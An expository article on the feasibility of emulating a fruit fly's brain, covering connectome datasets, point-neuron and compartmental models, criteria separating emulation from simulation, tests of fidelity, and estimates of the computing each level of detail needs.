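# Emulating a fruit fly's brain on a computer: feasibility, computing needs and missing knowledge

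## The fly's brain, its wiring diagrams and the models built on them

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model of an entire brain that produces its outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at a stated level of detail. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a natural candidate for an early attempt because it walks, flies, courts, finds its way and remembers smells with relatively few neurons. It has about 140,000 in its brain and another 20,000 in its nerve cord (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*), while a human brain has some 86 billion. Since 2024 researchers have had nearly complete maps of how the fly's neurons connect, and they have begun to run computer models based on them.

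A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. At rest, the inside is some tens of millivolts below the outside. Input from other neurons raises or lowers this voltage. If the voltage rises past a threshold, a spiking neuron fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a millisecond, travels along the cell's branches and is about the same size however strong the input was. Some fly neurons never spike and instead send graded signals, which vary continuously with their voltage.

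Most signals pass between neurons at chemical synapses, where an arriving spike makes the sending neuron release a transmitter, a small molecule that drifts across a narrow gap and acts on the receiving neuron. A transmitter can excite the receiving neuron, pushing it towards its threshold, or inhibit it, holding it back. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, treat acetylcholine in the fly as excitatory and both GABA (γ-aminobutyric acid) and glutamate as inhibitory. This is a rule of thumb, because glutamate can either excite or inhibit in the fly, as Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) note in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, the paper behind the best-known whole-brain fly model. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine fit the scheme less well, because they often act as neuromodulators, chemicals that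 change how neurons and synapses respond. Neurons can also connect directly through gap junctions, channels that let current flow from one cell into the next.

### The parts of the nervous system

Most of the neurons in the fly's brain are for seeing. Of the 139,255 neurons that Dorkenwald and colleagues counted, 77,536 lie entirely within the optic lobes, which sit behind the compound eyes, or the small ganglia of the three simple eyes. Another 8,053 carry visual signals inward to the central brain, and 524 carry signals back out to the optic lobes. The central brain has 32,388 neurons of its own. Smell signals enter it at the antennal lobe. Taste and touch signals from the head arrive largely at the suboesophageal zone, where most of the 106 motor neurons that move the head and mouthparts also have branches. The brain therefore contains a complete path from tasting sugar to extending the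 proboscis.

Much fly research concerns two structures in the central brain, the mushroom body and the central complex. The mushroom body stores memories of odours. Each odour activates a small set of its Kenyon cells, and when dopamine arrives together with the odour, the synapses from those cells onto the mushroom body's output neurons weaken, which changes how the output neurons respond to that odour. Asis (2026) builds on this mechanism in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. The central complex handles navigation. It includes a ring of neurons that works as a compass. When the fly turns, activity moves round the ring and tracks the turn. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gives the ring as an example of the field's main hope, that one can work out what a circuit does from its wiring.

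The motor neurons of the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain through the neck to the cord, and around 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. Descending neurons seldom connect directly to motor neurons, according to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, so much of the processing that turns a command into a step happens in circuits inside the cord. Bates and colleagues found that the strongest influences on a motor neuron generally come from sense organs in the same part of the body. A map of the brain alone therefore omits much of what produces behaviour. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the newer map, called the earlier ones "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*.

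### Making a connectome

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The finest branches of a fly neuron are less than 200 nanometres across, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to follow through dense tissue, so mapping them depends on electron microscopy.

Researchers first stain the nervous system with heavy metals, which make cell membranes stand out in the images, and then cut it up. Bates and colleagues cut one fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 sections about 45 nanometres thick, collected them on tape and imaged them at 4 nanometres per pixel. The team behind the male map instead cut its specimen into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a very thin layer, as the British research funder UKRI recounts in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. This work took seven microscopes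 about a year.

Software aligns the images into one volume and traces each neuron through it. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, Google Research, 2026) describes one tracing tool, the flood-filling network, which starts at a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Automatic tracing still breaks neurons into fragments and fuses neighbouring ones, and people correct these errors by hand. This proofreading took 33 to 44 person-years for each adult map.

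Another program finds the synapses. In the fly, one release site usually faces several receiving neurons, and connectome builders count each pairing as a separate synapse. For the male map, the program's precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.81, so about 18% of the synapses it reported were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Such errors matter less where two neurons share many synapses, so analysts often discard connections with fewer than five.

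The last step is to predict each neuron's transmitter. A trained network identifies the most likely transmitter at each release site from the site's appearance in the images, and the builders combine the predictions for all of a neuron's sites. Shiu and colleagues classed a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its release sites looked like GABA or glutamate sites, and otherwise as excitatory. This rule treats each neuron as having the same effect on all its partners. It also classes the dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons, about 7% of the total, as excitatory, for lack of a better option.

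The result is a signed matrix. Each row and each column stands for a neuron, and each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, with a plus sign if the sender excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. For a neuron that makes 100 synapses onto another, the entry is +100 if it releases acetylcholine and −100 if it releases GABA. The matrix used in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) combines about 50 million synapses into about 15 million nonzero entries, fewer than one in a thousand of all entries. These range from −2,405 to +1,897, though most are below 100 in size. They are anatomical counts and don't include how much current a synapse passes or what the receiving cell does with it.

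### FlyWire, BANC and MaleCNS

The first connectome, of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, dates from 1986. The connectome of the fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory where the worm project began. Three large datasets now cover the adult fly.

FlyWire covers the brain of one female but not her nerve cord, so its descending neurons end at the neck. A Princeton-led consortium of laboratories and volunteers published it in October 2024. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) covers both structures in another female and appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. MaleCNS covers the brain and cord of a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it, with about 166,700 neurons, in *Cell* on 3 September as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous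 system connectome*. The more exact figures below come from the preprint of the previous autumn, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025).

| Dataset | Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses with a traced neuron on both sides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | about 42% | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| BANC | Female brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | 155,916 | 18% | Bates and colleagues |
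| MaleCNS | Male brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,691 | 40% | Berg and colleagues |

These percentages are low for maps described as "complete", mostly because neither software nor proofreaders have attached many of the thin twigs on the receiving side of synapses to a neuron. In FlyWire, 93.7% of release sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of receiving sites do. The maps therefore contain nearly all the neurons, but their counts of synapses between neurons are samples of the true counts, and the sampling rate differs from map to map. BANC's neuron total also includes cells that people have proofread only roughly, and the dataset lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe.

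*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that the average Kenyon cell sends out only 36.6 synaptic links in BANC, compared with roughly 200 in an earlier map of the whole brain. A modeller who gives every synapse the same strength in both datasets therefore ends up with Kenyon cells several times weaker in one of them, for reasons unrelated to biology. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) examined this problem in a single circuit. The study extracted the compass neurons from four flies' connectomes, then made five further versions in which the fly stayed the same but one step of the reconstruction changed, such as the synapse detector or the amount of proofreading. The number of neurons varied only from 409 to 434, but the number of connections ranged from 15,440 to 28,942. Processing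 alone could change the wiring about as much as switching to a different fly.

### Why one brain has several neuron counts

Papers on FlyWire models give 127,400, 138,639 or 139,255 neurons for the same brain, mostly because FlyWire releases numbered snapshots as proofreading advances. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains that snapshot 630, from 2023, had 127,978 neurons, with the central brain finished but the optic lobes only about 80% complete, and that most of the missing cells were photoreceptors. Snapshot 783 filled in the optic lobes and brought the total to 139,255. Shiu and colleagues built their model on snapshot 630 and included 127,400 neurons, although their paper came out on the same day as the one announcing 139,255.

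Smaller differences in the neuron count arise when people turn a snapshot into a model. They don't mean that part of the brain was discovered or lost. *fly brain*, a code page for a version of Shiu's model, lists 138,639 neurons, 616 fewer than the full count, probably because the builders dropped neurons with no usable connection in their table. Filtering can have that effect. When Dorkenwald and colleagues required at least five synapses per connection, they found connections among only 134,181 neurons. Asis, also working from snapshot 783, ended up with 139,248.

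### From a matrix to a running model

To turn the matrix into a model, one needs a rule for what each neuron does with its input. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, a model neuron with no spatial shape, whose whole state is one or a few numbers. In the version that Shiu and colleagues used there are two numbers: the voltage v, and the synaptic drive g, which records recent input. Between spikes they change as follows:

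> dv/dt = (E − v + g) / T
>
> dg/dt = −g / τ

Here E is the resting voltage, −52 mV. The leak, E − v, pulls the voltage back towards rest. A positive drive g pushes the voltage up, and a negative one pushes it down. T, the product of the membrane's resistance and capacitance, is 20 milliseconds; the larger it is, the more slowly the voltage responds. The drive fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds.

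A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV, its drive g returns to zero, and it cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The drive of each partner changes 1.8 milliseconds after the neuron fires, by 0.275 mV times the matrix entry for that pair.

Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest, and A fires once. B's drive jumps to 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV, and its voltage starts to climb at 27.5 / 20, or about 1.4 mV per millisecond. The drive fades as the voltage climbs, so B peaks at −47.7 mV after 9.2 milliseconds, short of the threshold, and then falls back toward rest.

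If A fires twice, 5 milliseconds apart, the second input adds to what remains of the first and raises the drive from 10.1 to 37.6 mV. Less than 3 milliseconds later, B's voltage crosses −45 mV and B fires. An inhibitory neuron with 40 synapses onto B can prevent this if its signal arrives at the same time as A's second signal. The drive then rises by only 27.5 − 11 = 16.5 mV, and B's voltage peaks near −45.3 mV, so B does not fire.

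The equations also give the smallest single volley that makes a resting neuron fire. After a jump in drive of size W, the voltage rises above rest by (W/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)), with t in milliseconds, which peaks at 0.157 W. A rise of 7 mV therefore takes a jump of about 44.5 mV, or 162 synapses at once. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, which runs the same model neuron on BANC, also gives a figure of roughly 160. A single synapse moves the voltage by 0.04 mV. Since a typical connection has fewer than ten synapses, most neurons in such a model fire only when many partners are active within a few milliseconds, or when a few strongly connected ones fire rapidly.

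Every neuron in the model has the same constants, whatever its type. Shiu and colleagues took all but one of them from earlier recordings and models. They chose the remaining one, 0.275 mV per synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second would drive a proboscis motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. A whole-brain model like this one, with point neurons wired by the connectome and little other biology, is coarse. It left out gap junctions and most neuromodulation and gave every neuron a resting firing rate of zero (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), but it still predicted many of the fly's responses to taste and touch.

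The main alternative to the point neuron is the compartmental model, which divides a neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels (membrane pores that carry current). In this model, signals take time to travel along a branch and weaken on the way, and one branch can be active while another is quiet. Building one requires the full shape of the cell and the density of every kind of channel along its branches. Electron microscopy provides the shape but not the channel densities. Groups have built detailed multicompartment models of the nematode's nervous system, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) contrasts one of them, BAAIWorm, with the fly model, whose neurons are highly simplified.

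Coarse models treat each neuron as a single point with one voltage, which suits fly neurons rather poorly. In a typical mammalian neuron, signals pass from the input branches through the cell body to the output branch. In most fly neurons, the cell body sits off to one side, and input and output synapses mingle on the same branches. The branches of certain large fly neurons work as several compartments, somewhat independently of one another. Dorkenwald and colleagues point to CT1, a visual neuron with 5,080 input partners and 6,399 output partners, and suggest that such compartments should perhaps replace whole cells as the units of the wiring diagram.

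## What would count as emulating a fly

In Shiu and colleagues' model, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis fires when the sugar-sensing neurons fire. A one-line program that fires the motor neuron whenever sugar is present could produce the same result. The two differ only in the steps between the sugar and the motor neuron, and those steps determine whether something counts as a whole-brain emulation.

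### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the term from computer science, where an emulator reproduces the low-level functions of one computer in software that runs on another. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. A footnote makes this exact. Take a system with a state x, a rule f by which the input I changes the state, and a rule g by which the state produces an output O:

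> x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))
>
> O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if the two systems' states can be matched one-to-one so that F is the same rule as f.

A lamp with a push button illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation. The lamp is either on or off, and each press switches it. A program that counts the presses and outputs "lit" whenever the count is odd will always match the lamp. But the count can be any whole number, so the program's states can't be matched one-to-one with the lamp's two states, and the program only simulates the lamp. A program that stores a single 0 or 1 and flips it at each press emulates the lamp.

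No computer model of a brain could meet the strict definition for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences between two starting states growing until the two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. By this standard, an emulated fly has to turn left about as often as the original might have in the same circumstances, but not at the same instant.

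The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. The report also describes a virtual fly whose artificial neural network learned, partly by imitation, to reproduce the walking and flight paths of real flies. This too is a simulation, however well it flies, because the network's units don't correspond to a fly's neurons.

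What counts as an emulation also depends on the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Networks of spiking point neurons are at level 4, compartmental models with ion channels are at level 5, and models that add the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules are at level 6. Most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap expected a human emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, though two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which include the states and locations of protein complexes.

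A modeller can leave out the details below a given level only if the behaviour at that level is insensitive to them, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. One can predict the light of a laser without following each atom, but small eddies in a turbulent fluid keep changing the large ones, so a prediction of the flow can't leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence at every practical level.

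### A minimum list of parts

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* grades models on seven biological scales and defines a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. The last column of the table follows the wording on the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Minimal brain emulation |
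|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | About the whole body | About all of the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One type | Diverse types, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Some diversity |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | Fixed connections | Connections that also grow and disappear | Not on the list |
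| Neuron detail | Undefined units | Compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |
| Time resolution | No time | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The full report defines a "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Shiu and colleagues' model has 127,400 neurons, or 91.5% of the 139,255 in the finished map, so it meets the report's threshold but not the website's. This difference has no biological significance. The later copy of the model, with 138,639 neurons, meets both thresholds.

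Cell types are a more serious obstacle, because the model distinguishes neurons only by whether they excite or inhibit their partners, which is one step short of "some diversity" on the report's scale. It is also debatable whether the model meets the connectome requirement, since FlyWire's synapse counts are only samples of the true ones. The best-known whole-brain fly model therefore probably falls just short of the minimum.

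A network with all the right parts but badly wrong synaptic strengths would be a poor model, yet it would meet the minimum even if every neuron in it fired constantly. The report therefore treats faithfulness, which is how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference, as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure.

Schons, the physician who led the project, sets a stricter standard. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, he reserves the label "biologically faithful" for models that have compartmental neurons, connections that grow and disappear, non-neural cells, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he gives a shorter list and says that no existing model has everything on it. He also says that the 2024 fly model does not fly, socialise, learn or sing.

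Despite the word "faithful", this is still a list of parts, and any such list assumes which parts matter. If point neurons are enough for a fly, a model built from them could match the animal in every experiment and still not meet Schons's requirements. If they aren't enough, a model could meet the minimal standard and match the fly in almost none of them. So we can use the lists to classify a model, but we need tests to find out whether it works.

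### Tests, from weak to strong

There is no agreed set of tests for brain emulations. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) review candidate tests for human emulations and conclude that nobody yet knows which are necessary, which overlap, or what score would be good enough. For a fly, there are six kinds of test, ordered here roughly from weakest to strongest.

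A single reflex is the weakest evidence of emulation, because many mechanisms can produce it. A single rhythm is not much better. *ApproxBrain* (2026) re-examines a published model of walking built from 4,604 neurons in a map of the male nerve cord. A pulse of current into one descending neuron starts the model. The published criterion required its motor neurons' activity to score at least 0.5 for oscillation after the first 230 milliseconds. Walking needs a rhythm, but this score doesn't measure whether six legs would step in the right order or hold the animal up. The released model has a reduced version that keeps only the stimulated neuron, the 144 motor neurons and three interneurons. If three interneurons are enough to produce the rhythm, the rhythm is not evidence that the model represents the other 4,456 neurons correctly.

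It is much harder to produce many behaviours in a closed loop, where the model's movements change what its senses receive next. Researchers have distinguished over 100 behavioural states in adult flies from posture alone, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A good model would also have to switch between them under the same conditions as a fly. Hungry flies tend to seek cooler places and fed ones warmer places, and females refuse males for a while after mating. A model without internal states would respond the same way before and after feeding or mating, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a similar test for a simulated worm. It should react as the animal would when poked or exposed to light, and keep behaving like the animal instead of diverging as errors build up.

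A third test compares the model's activity with recordings from living brains, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model works correctly inside. Linssen and Koene list measures such as how much each neuron fires, how its spikes are spaced and which neurons fire together. Some mismatches will come from the numerical method rather than the modelled biology. If the simulation's time steps are too long, for instance, neurons can fire in a synchrony that disappears with shorter steps. A match doesn't prove that the model has the right circuit either, because different circuits can produce identical activity. Two neurons that always fire together may be driving each other, or a third neuron may be driving both.

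Silencing or activating neurons can separate these cases. Experimenters can use light to silence or activate chosen neurons in a living fly, and modellers can make the same change to the corresponding model neurons and predict the result. This test comes closest of the six to the definition of emulation because it examines cause and effect. Shiu and colleagues tested their model this way on feeding and antennal grooming, although the model had no body and was never run in a closed loop. A model can therefore pass a demanding test on two behaviours without having been given an easier one on twenty, so a claim of success needs to state both the kind of test and the range of behaviour.

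To reproduce learning over days, the model must also change in the right way while still doing everything else. Flies get used to repeated stimuli, males remember rejection, and past fights affect later ones in both sexes. The report's scale for learning runs from seconds to years, but laboratory flies live 25 to 85 days on average, so a test of their learning doesn't need to cover years.

The last test is whether an emulation matches one particular fly. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right and whether they prefer or avoid light, and these habits persist for days. One could measure such habits in a fly, scan its brain, and see whether its emulation could be picked out from those of twenty other flies. Linssen and Koene point out that the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Similarly, the emulation of a fly that turns left too often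 should do the same, because the aim is resemblance rather than skill.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a virtual fly walks well because engineers trained a separate controller to move its legs, while the connectome model only sets the speed and direction. It would pass a behavioural test for walking but fail a test that silenced a neuron real flies need for stepping, because the controller has no such neuron. Its leg movements would count only as simulation, even if the brain model counted as emulation. An easier check is to compare the model with a rewired control, a copy of the network with its connections shuffled but chosen statistics kept. If the fly walks just as well with shuffled wiring, the walk doesn't depend on the exact wiring. The 2026 claim of an "uploaded" fly raises the question of whether the wiring produces the behaviour.

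Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, from an individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other. A faithful model of an average fly would count as a generic emulation, which would be enough for most scientific uses. The average is a slightly odd target, though, because if half of all flies lean left and half lean right, the average fly has no lean and is unlike most flies. Present models are neither generic nor individual, since they combine the wiring of one female with electrical constants from other animals.

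The third case is a model that behaves correctly but cannot learn. It could qualify as a minimal brain emulation, because plasticity isn't on that list. It could also qualify as what Sandberg and Bostrom call a functional brain emulation, which produces a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity. It could not be a species-generic emulation, which needs the full capacity to learn. If the scan captured synaptic strengths accurately, the model would still have whatever the fly had learned before it died, and for a few seconds it might be indistinguishable from the animal. After a few days of experience, its behavior would be plainly wrong. Such a model could reasonably be called "an emulation of a fly over one minute", which is a much smaller achievement than emulating a fly without a time limit.

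### The argument for feasibility

The argument that people can emulate a fly within the coming decades has six premises. It also assumes, as Sandberg and Bostrom do for human brains, that whatever matters in brain activity is computable and that the brain and some parts of the body are enough to produce the behaviour. For a fly, those parts must include the nerve cord.

How strictly each premise must hold depends on the test the emulation has to pass. Reproducing a feeding reflex takes little more than part of the wiring and a crude neuron model, while emulating an individual fly requires that fly's own connectome and parameters. Giving up one premise also often makes the others harder to satisfy.

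1. **Computing power suffices.** An affordable machine can run a model of the fly's nervous system at the level of detail required. If this is false, complete knowledge of the fly would not be enough until hardware improved. Slowness alone would not refute the premise, because Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, and a virtual body can wait for a slow brain.

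2. **Existing maps give the wiring.** The connectomes are complete and accurate enough to build on. If they aren't, a model may fail because of a missing synapse even when its neurons are right, and researchers will need better maps before they can tell the two kinds of failure apart.

3. **Simple neurons plus the wiring carry most of the behaviour.** This amounts to scale separation at the level of point neurons. To deny it is to expect coarse models to keep succeeding on short paths, such as the one from sugar to proboscis, and to fail on much of the rest. Emulation could still be possible with compartments and ion channels, but it would take more computing and far more measurement. A sceptic about this premise can therefore still believe that a fly emulation is feasible.

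4. **Modellers can find the unknown parameters by fitting.** They adjust the values that no map contains until the model matches recordings or behaviour. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene, who had attended the Oxford workshop, objects that its white paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structure and neglected system identification, the task of working out the rules of an unknown system. If fitting fails, a model could agree with every recording used to build it and go wrong in the first new situation. Researchers would then have to measure the parameters directly, perhaps for thousands of cell types.

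5. **Modellers can ignore or add the biology that coarse models omit.** Gap junctions, neuromodulators, plasticity and non-neural cells either make little difference or can go into the model later. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the report's short summary, lists as an open question which structures are essential and which are merely "nice-to-have". It isn't enough for a critic to show that an omitted mechanism matters, since modellers could respond by adding it. The premise fails only if some mechanism both matters and resists inclusion, for example because nobody can work out its rules.

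6. **Researchers can collect the needed data in time.** The same summary names experimental data, and not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Someone who rejects only this premise accepts that a fly can be emulated and disputes the date: the measurements would be possible in principle but too slow, too expensive or too low a priority for anyone to finish them in the coming decades.

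## How much computing a fly brain needs

Whether an affordable machine can run a model of the fly's nervous system depends on how detailed the model is. The usual measure of the computing a model needs is the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, that the computer must perform to simulate one second of the fly's life. A machine that can perform that many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) runs the model in real time, while a machine a tenth as fast takes ten seconds to simulate each second.

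### Point neurons

A simulator that moves forward in fixed time steps has two jobs. It updates every neuron at every step, and it delivers each spike to the neurons on the receiving end. Sandberg and Bostrom write the cost of one simulated second as the sum of the two:

> operations = (c_U × N / dt) + (c_P × F × N × p)

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating one neuron once takes c_U operations, and delivering one spike through one synapse takes c_P.

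The fly brain has about 140,000 neurons (N), and FlyWire's 50 million synapses average about 357 per neuron (p). The usual time step is 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. Each update of Shiu and colleagues' leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes roughly ten operations: four to change the voltage, one to let the synaptic drive fade, and a few more to check the threshold and the refractory period. Delivering a spike across a synapse takes one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's drive.

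The updates then take 10 × 140,000 × 10,000 = 14 billion operations per simulated second. If the average neuron fires ten times a second, processing the spikes takes another 10 × 50 million = 0.5 billion. The total is 14.5 billion FLOP/s. The graphics processor (GPU) used in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) has a peak speed of 10.8 trillion FLOP/s, about 700 times as much.

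The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total, in billions of FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None (0.1 ms step, 10 spikes per second) | 14.5 |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 14 |
| 40 spikes per second | 16 |
| 120 million synapses instead of 50 million | 15.2 |
| 1 ms step | 1.9 |
| A separate calculation for every synapse at every step, ten operations each | 5,000 |
| Multiplying the whole wiring matrix, zeros included, at every step | 390,000 |

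The firing rate has little effect on the computing needed, because neurons would have to average 280 spikes a second for delivering spikes to take as much computing as updating neurons. The number of synapses also has little effect, which helps because FlyWire's count is only a sample and the true total may be nearer 120 million.

The amount of computing needed depends most on how the program models synapses. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, every synapse's effect fades at the same rate, so the computer can add all of a neuron's inputs into one number without tracking which synapse each came from. If each synapse instead weakened with use and recovered in its own way, and the program updated all of them at every step, the computing needed would rise about 350-fold. The program can avoid much of that work because a resting synapse recovers along a known curve. It can skip the synapse until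 the next spike arrives and then calculate how far it has recovered. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, such event-driven methods cut the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude.

The same method works for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage also follows a known curve between inputs. If each arriving spike takes about 20 operations, including those needed to maintain a queue of future events, simulating a fly brain that averages 0.1 spikes per neuron per second takes only 100 million FLOP/s. The advantage disappears at an average of about 14 spikes per neuron per second. Gap junctions would also undermine the method, because they pass current all the time and leave no intervals without input to skip.

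The model needs little memory. Storing three numbers per neuron, at four bytes each, takes 1.7 megabytes. Each connection takes eight bytes, four to identify the receiving neuron and four for the weight. The wiring therefore takes 120 megabytes for the 15 million merged connections, or 400 megabytes if 50 million synapses are stored separately.

Published figures per neuron lead to the same conclusion. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, or 0.6 to 5.6 billion FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate above comes to 100 operations per millisecond because it uses ten time steps per millisecond. Schons allows much more, 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes, for what he calls an uncomplicated neuron, which has 100 to 10,000 parameters. For 140,000 neurons, that is at most 1.4 trillion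 FLOP/s and 14 gigabytes, and he concludes that consumer gaming hardware can run a fly brain.

### Branches, ion channels and molecules

Compartmental models need more computing because the computer has to update every piece of a neuron separately. The standard equations for ion channels are the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a count showing that one compartment requires about 120 operations for each step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

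The total depends on how many compartments a fly neuron needs, which nobody knows. The more complex of two scenarios in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses five per neuron. The brain would then have 700,000 compartments and need 840 billion FLOP/s. With a hundred per neuron, it would need 17 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using the number of synapses as a rough estimate of the number of compartments in an anatomically accurate model. The fly brain would then have 50 million compartments, and it would need 60 trillion FLOP/s. Time steps of 0.025 milliseconds, which the fast-changing channels might require, would quadruple all three FLOP/s figures.

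The 2025 report gives the peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs as over 100 exaFLOP/s (10^20 operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 per GPU. At that speed, the model with one compartment per synapse would use 6% of one GPU. In practice it would use far more, because programs seldom get near the peak and ion-channel equations may need more precision than 16 bits allow. The report still estimates that a single modern GPU is enough for the fly in both of its scenarios. Memory is not a problem, since ten four-byte values for each of 50 million compartments take up 2 gigabytes.

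A model that also tracks molecules has to follow the concentration of each kind in each compartment. If it follows 100 kinds in 50 million compartments, updates them every millisecond and uses 20 operations per update, it needs 10^14 FLOP/s on top of the electrical model. Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions, scaled down to the fly's synapse count, give 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 5,000 times as much, because they include ten times as many compartments, ten times as many steps per second and 50 times as many operations per update. There is little evidence for either set of assumptions. Many concentrations change slowly enough for steps of a millisecond or longer, but calcium next to an open channel changes too fast for that, so a realistic model would probably mix fast and slow updates and fall between the two figures.

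Simulations that follow every atom, known as molecular dynamics, usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware. An ion channel can take milliseconds to open. The 2025 report describes simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time as unrealistic at present, and says the method is expected to contribute indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models.

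### The 2008 table, scaled down

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap tabulates the computing and memory needed to emulate a human brain at each of their levels of detail, assuming 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. A fly brain has 1.4 millionths as many neurons but only 0.05 millionths as many synapses, so scaling the figures down by neuron count gives an estimate 28 times higher than scaling by synapse count.

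| Level | Human brain, FLOP/s | Fly, scaled by neurons | Fly, scaled by synapses | Fly's memory (synapses to neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^10 | 0.4–11 GB |
| 5. Compartments and ion channels | 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 0.5–14 GB |
| 6. Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^17 | 50 GB–1.4 TB |
| 7. Proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^18 | 0.5–14 TB |
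| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 5–140 TB |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | 50 TB–1.4 PB |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 1.4 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^35 | over 10^19 bytes |

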